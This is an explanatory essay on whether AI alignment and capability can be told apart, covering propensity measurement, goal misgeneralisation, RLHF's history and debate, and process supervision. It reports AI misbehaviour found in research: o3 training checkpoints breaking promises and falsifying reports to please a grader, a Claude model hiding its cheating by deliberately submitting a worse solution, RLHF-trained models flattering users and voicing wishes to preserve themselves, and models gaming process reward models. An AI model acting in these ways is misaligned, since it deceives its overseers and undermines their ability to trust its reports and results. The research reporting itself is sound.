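Even saying that a model "can" do a task requires a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies a task as out of a model's reach if the model fails every one of a large number of attempts, for example 128. That many failures in a row suggest with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/128, or 2.3%. A task counts as feasible only if the success rate is above some chosen margin. Tasks between the two limits get neither label.

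### Do the two vary separately in real models?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* that ability and safe choices do not reliably go together. They tested AI agents that operate a smartphone for the user. They collected 700 moments from real phone sessions when the agent's next action could do harm. In one, the user has asked for a song and the app requires a paid subscription. The agent can act safely by stopping to ask, or unsafely by paying. It can also tap somewhere irrelevant, which does no harm but shows no judgement either.

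An agent called AutoGLM 9B avoided harm in 90.5% of cases, but it chose the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in the other 71.5%. Kimi 2.5 and MAI-UI 8B both scored 48.7% on ordinary phone tasks, but Kimi 2.5 chose the safe action in 37.3% of risky moments and MAI-UI 8B in 17.4%. The difference remains if we count only the moments when they did something relevant (60.3% and 37.9%).

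These results are strong evidence against treating harmlessness as alignment, but weaker evidence about the agents' motives. An agent may pay for the subscription because it misread the page, and Tang and colleagues did not test whether each agent could tell which action the user wanted.

Psychologists who design exams have long had formulas for ability, and researchers have recently extended them to tendencies. In a standard version, the chance of success on a question is σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)). Here *θ* is the ability of the person or system, *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* sets how sharply ability matters, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency, or "propensity", can hurt performance when there is too much of it as well as too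 little. They multiply two such curves:

σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

Here *θ* is the strength of the tendency. After some rescaling, success is likely when *θ* lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. One of the tendencies tested is a preference for red over blue. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, a model that slightly prefers red will choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference will cause the mistake.

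The team pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and estimated their tendencies from the answers. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and ability and tendency together predicted success better than either alone. But they had to use easy questions, because on ordinary benchmarks differences in ability obscure differences in tendency. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides materials for measuring other tendencies in the same way.

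This supports the view that what a model can do and what it tends to do are separate quantities, but the formulas don't identify alignment. When there is no upper limit, so that more of a tendency never hurts, the second formula turns into the first. Model B's willingness to try has no upper limit in this sense, because trying more often always raises its score. A researcher who had only the curve could not tell whether it described a tendency or an ability.

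### When skill carries over and the goal does not

A gap between what a system can do and what it does can also appear after training, when the system meets a new situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level.

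They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles expertly, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They had kept their skill on the new levels without pursuing the goal their makers intended. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do far more damage than an incompetent one.

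Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in a new setting: that it was pursuing some reward, or that it was a "device" following a rule that nobody had optimised for anything. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour is still more probable on the first explanation. This defines "trying" without requiring anyone to look inside the system, but it doesn't identify which goal the agent has. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level, and the team needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description.

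Another of their experiments shows that whether an agent's behavior counts as a mistake can depend on what its designers intended. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which did not distinguish between seeking lines and seeking yellow things. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. That choice is a mistake if the designers wanted lines, but correct if they wanted yellow things.

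When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere if its position in training varied within the last fifth of the level. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that learned to go for the coin in the new levels without any further reward there. These results suggest that the agents did not lack the ability to reach a coin. But someone with no interest in alignment who only wanted a program that played CoinRun well would also have varied the training levels.

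### Training that changes what a model aims at

Researchers could find out that the CoinRun agents weren't pursuing the coin by moving it. Language models are a harder case. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores their answers, and a model may learn to aim for high scores. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that aims to do what they want.

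*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate alignment from capability by changing what a model believes. The team, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it. If the two copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose wishes influence the model more.

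They tried this on saved versions from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions were not the o3 that the public used. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

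A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The team also tested choices that don't matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The influence of those three relative to one another changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

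The main evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short, simple tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. The team checked whether later versions were just better at absorbing the documents and concluded that this did not explain the rise. The research group Redwood Research had trained two other models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. Those models also gave the grader's wishes more weight than the originals did, though the change was large in one and small in the other.

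If the finding holds more widely, training meant only to make a model more capable can also change its aims. The finding is a problem for the Codex test too, because the test detects models that perform below their ability. A model that seeks the grader's approval will do its best work when the grader and user want the same thing, so elicitation will find no gap.

### Where the test fails

Elicitation can fail to bring out everything a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having an ability (competence) from showing it (performance), and warns that failing to show an ability does not prove that a model lacks it. If the best available prompts raise Model B only to 75%, researchers will report a gap of 15 points and wrongly conclude that the model can do no better. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning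 Model to Have a Capability?*, note that the field had started measuring capabilities without examining what it means for a model to be able to do something.

One response is to leave hidden abilities out of the definition of capability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do under a stated test procedure. It does not infer intentions from outputs, because several incompatible accounts of a model's workings can fit the same outputs. This makes capability easy to measure, but saying that a model "can't" do something then means only that it didn't do it under that procedure, and whether a failure counts as inability or unwillingness depends on the choice of procedure.

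A model might also hide an ability on purpose. If B recognised every attempt at elicitation and still solved 60% of the tasks, it would look exactly like A. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in April 2026, in which a Claude model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding its cheating rather than its skill, so this is not quite the case that would defeat the test, but it does show that a model can lower its own score to mislead people. A zero gap is therefore weakest as evidence in very capable models that know when people are testing them, which is also where the stakes are highest.

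The last difficulty is how to classify training that teaches a model to follow instructions. A model asked to explain a contract to a ten-year-old may return another page of legal prose. If it did not understand the request, teaching it what such requests mean gives it a new ability. If it understood but continued in the style of the contract anyway, training it to comply changes what it does with an ability it already had. The second condition in the Codex test draws this distinction. But the same training examples can teach both things, and a higher score doesn't show how much of each the model learned.

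### From properties of systems to kinds of research

The LessWrong questioner's second complaint was that many techniques proposed for alignment also make models more capable. One commenter replied that the distinction wasn't fuzzy, because "alignment" should refer only to methods that keep working once AI is much more capable than people. The questioner accepted that a definition based on avoiding extinction made the distinction relatively clear, but asked again about intent alignment, where RLHF seems to improve both alignment and capability. The answer to the chess objection doesn't help here, because it shows that alignment and capability are different properties of a system, and the second complaint is about research.

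Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that "alignment" and "capability" are mainly useful for describing AI systems, and that extending them to kinds of research is "a fraught endeavor". Two properties can be distinct even though most ways of changing one also change the other. Heating a gas in a sealed container, for example, raises both its temperature and its pressure. In the invented example, a method that got Model B to try every task would be pure alignment work by the Codex test, since it adds nothing to what B can do. But B's customers would see its score rise from 60% to 90% and might reasonably call that a more capable product.

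One of Ngo's three reasons why research is hard to sort by its effects on systems is that important research tends to have effects nobody foresaw. Darwin's work on barnacles and finches, for example, led to principles that cover all life. Some cases are still clear, such as a faster chip, which adds capability without changing a model's aims. The problem matters most for basic discoveries about how neural networks function, which could serve almost any purpose.

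His second reason is that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Those who expect alignment to be very hard tend to see most existing work as useless or harmful, while others defend the same work. A better definition would not settle this dispute, which is about how AI is likely to go wrong.

The third is that, for people worried about artificial general intelligence, most machine learning research belongs in neither category, because it improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to affect general systems much. Ngo calls this "applications research" and proposes sorting the rest by its methods and focus instead of its effects. He considers some published comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading, because they overlook how many people do applications research.

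## Did training on human feedback reduce risk or build better products?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned language models into much better products. Nobody has shown that it made AI more or less risky, because that depends on what would have happened without it. RLHF is still the best historical test of whether alignment research can be separated from capabilities research, because people who worried about catastrophic AI developed it for language models and published it as alignment work, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT.

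### How the method works

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, which teaches it how to respond but not which responses are better. RLHF teaches it that too. Ouyang and colleagues used both methods on GPT-3 to make the InstructGPT models.

They hired about 40 contractors, the "labelers", to write example answers. After training GPT-3 to imitate these, they had labelers rank between four and nine of a model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The rankings trained a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the scores predict which one a labeler will prefer:

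P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the preferences of labelers whose judgements it was trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%.

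Reinforcement learning came last. The language model answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person read these answers. A language model that only chased the score might find strange answers that the reward model overrated, so the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned by imitation:

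reward = *r* − β × log(*p*_new / *p*_old)

The two probabilities are the ones the new model and the imitation model give to the same answer, and β scales the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times more likely, the penalty is about 2.3β.

This procedure does not separate what a model is trying to do from how well it does it. People prefer correct, clear answers to wrong or muddled ones, so the reward model scores competence along with obedience and politeness. OpenAI's main measure of success was how often labelers preferred a model's answers, which a model could improve by trying harder to help or by getting better at the task.

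When a customer asked for something potentially harmful, the team had labelers put helpfulness first during training, although they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. At one stage labelers also judged whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers.

Labelers can reward only what looks right to them. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* warns that the method teaches a model to do whatever makes people press the "approve" button, including deceiving them. Such a model would win labelers' approval without being aligned in any of the three senses.

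### What InstructGPT showed

The best-known result is that labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had received no further training. This held even when Ouyang and colleagues added examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions.

They also compared the largest InstructGPT with other versions of GPT-3 of the same size:

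| Opponent | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after imitation training only | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on Google's reworded datasets | 78% |

GPT-3 could already do many tasks if prompted carefully, so much of the improvement came from getting a model to use abilities it already had. The small model's win over one a hundred times its size therefore doesn't show that it had more knowledge. This kind of improvement is closer to intent alignment than to new capability, but it is also what a customer would pay for.

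The comparison with the Google datasets from Wei and colleagues' project shows how closely InstructGPT's training followed demand. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and answering questions. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI trained InstructGPT mostly on its customers' own prompts, so the "user intent" it stated as its target was in practice the intent of its customers.

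The safety results were mixed. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied information, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Most of the InstructGPT models beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which people had preferred to a much larger GPT-3, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

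RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team called this an "alignment tax" because the alignment procedure lowered performance on other tasks people might care about. They greatly reduced it by mixing more of the original next-word training into the reinforcement learning, and labelers liked the results just as much.

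The tax is evidence that RLHF is not only capabilities research, because a method that only raised capability would not have lowered those scores. But "tax" is an odd name for the overall effect, because labelers preferred the aligned model by a wide margin, so a company selling it was better off even before the team had fixed the losses.

### From the papers to the chatbots

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recounts that he first wrote about the method in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He had considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The early experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined in 2017, then built a team to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its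 first project in 2019. In a later paper on summarising text, the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members then left to put it into OpenAI's products, and their work became InstructGPT.

Some researchers joined WebGPT, a browsing model, because they saw it as an alignment project. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says that ChatGPT, as he understands it, inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but left out the browsing, which was unreliable. In the comments, a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved at the time that the safety case for WebGPT was obviously bad.

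Anthropic was more open about building the thing it wanted to align. In its first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment* (2021), it aimed for an assistant that would be "helpful, honest, and harmless", a standard that OpenAI adopted for InstructGPT. In a passage Ngo quotes, Anthropic argued that researchers once had a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no highly capable general-purpose AI to study, but that large language models had removed that excuse. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing assistants so that it would have something to make safe, rather than making existing ones safer. Both descriptions fit, because Anthropic needed an assistant to experiment on, and the one it built was also the predecessor of a commercial product.

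Irving had meanwhile moved to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020. He then led work on Sparrow, a version adapted for conversation using RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title gave the goal as improving the "alignment of dialogue agents". But Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, remembers concluding that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", after expecting the method to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo considers Sparrow important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

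Hassabis's remark is good evidence of what RLHF did for products, because he had doubted it and had no need to defend it as safety work. Ngo made the same point more neutrally in *Defining alignment research*, two years before his critique. He gave RLHF as an example of alignment work that also raises capability, since it makes a model obey better and complete tasks more coherently.

### Christiano's defence

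Christiano never claimed that RLHF would be enough. In his 2023 essay, he says the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps helped by other AI systems, rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected the basic version to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

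Christiano wanted to work on remedies for the problems that training on human judgements would cause, work that became known as scalable oversight. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical because human judgements were expensive, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Most of the remedies also needed the same machinery as the basic version of the training. He therefore set out to show that the basic version worked. He argued that researchers would learn more about its failures by building it than by reasoning about them, and would gain engineering experience they would need later. He saw the implicit alternative as an alignment community that avoided any problem whose solution would make AI useful.

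He thought the harm was small. In his view, RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, imitation worked nearly as well, and developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. In a footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He compared holding back RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that making taxes more painful would turn the public against new ones.

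A commenter on the essay objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers did little harm by developing it first, but also little good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters a great deal, and that most scientific work has its effect this way.

That is a fair answer, but an early start helps everyone who can use the result. If Christiano's group brought RLHF forward by two years, safety researchers got two extra years to study its failures, and companies got two extra years to build chatbots with it. His defence works only if the researchers gained much more from this than the companies did. That would be true if the lack of RLHF was holding up safety research but not commercial development.

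Christiano gave evidence against the first half of that condition. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only on later models. He had expected some of them to become interesting in models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have worked on ideas that suited smaller models until somebody else developed RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument that the work had little impact. He did not accept that developing RLHF had done harm, and thought the better case for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped train large language models at all.

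### How much did ChatGPT owe to RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Christiano that RLHF was close to the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He also recalled that, before ChatGPT, people had defended RLHF to him by arguing that a lack of it was not holding back commercial products, because otherwise more commercially minded researchers would have been working on it.

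A Reuters report quoted in the discussion estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, faster than any earlier consumer app. Christiano attributed its success to its being built for conversation with ordinary users, its being easy to try, and most people not having noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought it would have done about as well without human feedback if it had been trained to imitate good conversations.

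The InstructGPT experiment does bear on Christiano's claim, but Ngo cites the wrong result from it. Ngo quotes the finding that people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model to a larger one, and mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had been "trained with supervised fine-tuning". The GPT-3 that lost to the small InstructGPT had received no such training. OpenAI's chart uses a 175-billion-parameter model with imitation training only as a baseline, measuring how often each model beats it. The 73% in the table above does test the claim, because it compares two models of the same size that differed in whether they had gone on from imitation to RLHF. People preferred the RLHF model almost three times as often as the other, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly as well".

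The figure may still overstate the model's advantage because, as the researcher Beth Barnes notes, OpenAI trained the model to please the same labelers who then judged it. Labelers who had produced none of the training data gave similar verdicts, but they came from the same firms as those who had. Ngo accepted in the comments that allowing for this could greatly reduce the apparent hundredfold advantage in size.

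Two later OpenAI models seemed to allow a more direct comparison, because the company trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF and text-davinci-002 without it. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest difference. One commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the older model, while another found it about equal to the newer one and more annoying. But OpenAI may have trained the two davinci models on different data. Both had also learned from people's ratings, because OpenAI trained the older one to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest. Some researchers count this kind of training as RLHF and others do not. A world "without RLHF" could therefore mean one without a particular algorithm or one in which nobody trained models on ratings. Chatbots would have been much worse in the second.

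A third piece of evidence is Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023 and that became notorious for hostile and erratic conversations. Habryka and Ngo both cite it as an example of a chatbot without RLHF, though Habryka was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. One commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Another suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers a little and does more to prevent bad ones. This would explain how RLHF could make a modest difference in ordinary tests but have a large commercial effect, since one alarming conversation can hurt a company more than many mediocre ones. The suggestion is plausible, but Sydney alone isn't enough evidence to establish it.

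Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreement when they discussed amounts. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion would add 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of that size. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks, because he expected the new money to be aimed more directly at general AI and feared the effects of a race. He thought RLHF deserved half the credit, which would make its share four to eight weeks. Both men were well informed, but no experiment could have checked their guesses.

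Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had told him that he was removing a commercial obstacle. Ngo adds that alignment researchers were deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that companies developed in 2022. Anthropic says it had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back, so ChatGPT would soon have had a rival. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Irving had taken his experience from OpenAI to DeepMind. Because the rivals were not independent, they are weak evidence of what would have happened if no alignment researcher had worked on RLHF. The potential profits suggest that some company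 would have found the method eventually, but nobody knows whether that would have taken months or years.

### The overhang argument

Another reason Christiano thought delay would do little good was that it would create an overhang, meaning unused potential that people could later exploit quickly. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate language models for longer, so progress would be slower at first and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. For the same reason, he preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because the lower cost leaves more room for a sudden increase in spending. He also believed that most of the effective safety work would happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems, which would make time at that stage more valuable than time beforehand.

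An invented example shows what the argument requires. Suppose a system's capability is the sum of its hardware and software points. At 6 points it is advanced enough for researchers to study dangerous behaviour in it, and at 10 it is dangerous. Hardware adds one point a year. Software work also adds one point a year if it starts at once, but three a year if it starts only after four years, because the easy improvements remain and everyone rushes to make them. In the second pair of cases, reaching 6 points also sets off a boom that triples hardware growth.

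| | Reaches 6 points | Reaches 10 points | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, steady hardware | Year 3 | Year 5 | 24 months |
| Late start, steady hardware | Year 4.5 | Year 5.5 | 12 months |
| Early start, boom | Year 3 | Year 4 | 12 months |
| Late start, boom | Year 4.5 | Year 5.2 | 8 months |

With steady hardware, an early start gives up 18 months of preparation before the 6-point stage and gains 12 months after it, so it is worth doing if a later month is worth more than 1.5 earlier ones. If success attracts investment and causes a boom, an early start gives up the same 18 months but gains only four, so a later month has to be worth more than 4.5 earlier ones. The overhang argument can be right in either case, but a boom triples how much a later month must be worth.

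ChatGPT did attract investment. *What just happened?* cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in US output in the first nine months of 2025. But Ngo mainly objects to how people used the argument. They would pick the input to AI progress that they wanted to speed up, and assume that some other input would stay scarce and limit the damage. Some defended faster algorithms this way, and others defended more spending or wider public awareness of what AI could do. If people speed up every input, none stays scarce enough to limit the damage. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling him that faster progress in algorithms would help use up a surplus of computing power. He says he later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply.

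A commenter defending the argument replied that Ngo had misread it. Nobody denied, the commenter said, that working faster now would bring dangerous AI sooner, but progress would be slower at each level of capability because the world would have fewer chips when AI reached that level. This would be true even if AI systems began to improve their own software, since they would have less hardware to do it with. The same commenter admitted that impressive demonstrations might lead companies to buy more hardware, and had not worked out the consequences. Another commenter argued that the hardware race would have come whenever AI took off, and that a later race would have been faster. The fourth row of the table is based on that assumption.

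The defenders are right about the logic, but Ngo is right that the argument is worth little without numbers, because in general terms it would justify speeding up almost anything. Christiano did not estimate how much hardware growth RLHF would cause or how much more valuable the later months would be. Even Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends much of Christiano's record in the same comments, thinks the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

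### Did it reduce risk?

Participants in the debate offered several guesses at how much RLHF sped up AI, but none at how much it advanced safety. A funder would need both to work out how RLHF changed the gap between when adequate safety methods arrive and when dangerous AI does.

Marks asks for this missing half in his reply to Ngo. He argues that present-day systems could cause a good deal of damage but mostly don't, in large part because they refrain from it. He also argues that they can help with tasks whose results nobody can check automatically, which makes them more useful for safety research. He agrees that RLHF was the right first step before anyone studied harder forms of oversight, because without this simple baseline nobody could have told whether a more complicated method was better. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.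 Marks's account is compatible with that, because he gives much of the credit to developers having built AI out of language models, which learn from human writing.

The good behaviour of today's models is evidence that training can make a model behave acceptably when people can judge the results. Christiano expected RLHF to work in those cases but to fail on systems whose work people cannot judge, and a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence of how those systems would behave.

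RLHF produced some knowledge that seems useful for safety, whatever its commercial effects. The summarisation paper measured how hard researchers could push a model towards a high score before its answers got worse. Commenters on Ngo's essay point out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most alignment research, praised the paper for looking for that failure in advance. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

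Other findings support both sides. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists evidence that larger models trained with RLHF tend to flatter their users and to express a wish to preserve themselves. A critic can say that RLHF caused these problems, or at least hid worse ones behind polite behavior. Christiano replied to the charge of hiding problems that researchers can still train models without RLHF for comparison, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. Whether that was a benefit depends on what researchers did with the examples. Ngo says that RLHF was supposed to lead to more principled oversight methods, which essentially never arrived.

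Christiano writes in the same essay that work on RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that whoever does it should be able to argue that it addresses an important failure. His examples of such work include training a model to answer correctly where human overseers cannot easily judge the answer, and correcting a model that has learned what people want but does something else. Using RLHF to make a chatbot's answers more popular with people who can already tell good answers from bad would not qualify on those grounds.

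## Do oversight, interpretability and automated alignment research also raise capability?

Oversight research has raised capability in published experiments. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could also raise capability, but the claim that it already has rests mostly on argument. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work of alignment researchers, needs a model that is good at AI research, and the same model could do capabilities research.

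### Marking the working

Scalable oversight was meant to fix RLHF's reliance on what looks right to people. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that three proposals for it were circulating around 2018. Irving wanted two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. Leike wanted AI assistants to help people judge the next, more capable system. Christiano wanted to combine many systems that imitate people into a safe agent that would, by design, be more capable than any of them.

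Process supervision is a simpler method, and its effects have been measured better. Outcome supervision trains a reward model on final answers, while process supervision trains it on each step, much as a maths teacher might mark a pupil's working as well as the answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

In one of their problems, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. A model calls the numerator *x*, writes *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, gets 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and finds that *x* = 14. Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancelled out would earn the same credit. Under process supervision, a person reads the lines in order, marks each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and stops at the first mistake.

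OpenAI's labelers produced about 800,000 of these marks on 75,000 solutions. From them, a version of GPT-4 learned to estimate the probability *p* that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

One bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. Six steps at 97% each give a score of 83%, but if one step falls to 20%, the score drops to 17%.

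To test the reward models, the team had another model write many solutions to each problem, took the solution that each reward model scored highest, and checked its final answer. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 difficult problems from MATH, a standard problem set. The team also used 234 questions from recent American school exams, which came out too late for GPT-4 to have seen them in pretraining. The last column below gives the results of taking the most common answer without using a reward model.

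| Exam | Process supervision | Outcome supervision | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC (a maths contest) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

This comparison is not quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome-supervised model had roughly ten times as many, while the process-supervised model had mostly wrong solutions that looked convincing. So the team trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process-supervised model instead of people to label them. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data tested.

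Lightman and colleagues also argued that the method is probably safer. It rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, which should make the reasoning easier to follow, and it is less likely to reward a model for reaching a good result by bad means. Alignment training had reduced InstructGPT's performance, a loss known as an "alignment tax". This method performed better than the less safe alternative, which the team called a "negative alignment tax", and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. They did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics, and said that nobody else did either.

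Their experiment measured only capability, using the share of correct final answers, and a team with no interest in safety could have run the same test. The team predicted a safety benefit but did not test for it. They deliberately did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether such training would make that model's reasoning more honest.

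An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, on primary-school mathematics, gives better evidence of a safety benefit. Process supervision and outcome supervision led to about the same accuracy, but models trained with process supervision reached fewer right answers through wrong reasoning. That looks like a gain in alignment with hardly any gain in capability. Lightman and colleagues think accuracy did not rise in that study because it used much less human feedback than theirs. If they are right, process supervision's effect on capability depends on how much human feedback a developer uses.

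### What reasoning models took from it

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists process reward models among the ways to train them and cites the OpenAI paper by Lightman and colleagues, so the link from that paper to reasoning models is documented. But the 2026 paper presents process reward models as a supplement to automatic checks of the final answer. The mainstream method is therefore closer to outcome supervision, which Lightman and colleagues considered harder to scrutinise.

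Process supervision also changed as it spread, because paying people to mark every step is expensive. Math-Shepherd replaces them with a calculation. It has a model finish a partial solution several times, then marks the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. A step that a mathematician would reject can still score well if the model usually recovers from it. The safety argument for process supervision had depended on a person endorsing the reasoning, and this version removes that person's judgment while keeping the accuracy benefit.

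Process supervision also failed to stop models from exploiting their rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) trained a model directly on the scores of a process reward model. The scores rose quickly, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The model had learned to write tidy, numbered reasoning that the reward model scored highly even when it contained a basic error. *VeriGate* therefore uses process supervision only where checking final answers teaches the model nothing, such as when it gets every attempt at a problem wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes the weakness to process reward models being trained models themselves, which can be exploited and are hard to inspect. It proposes programmed checks of each step instead.

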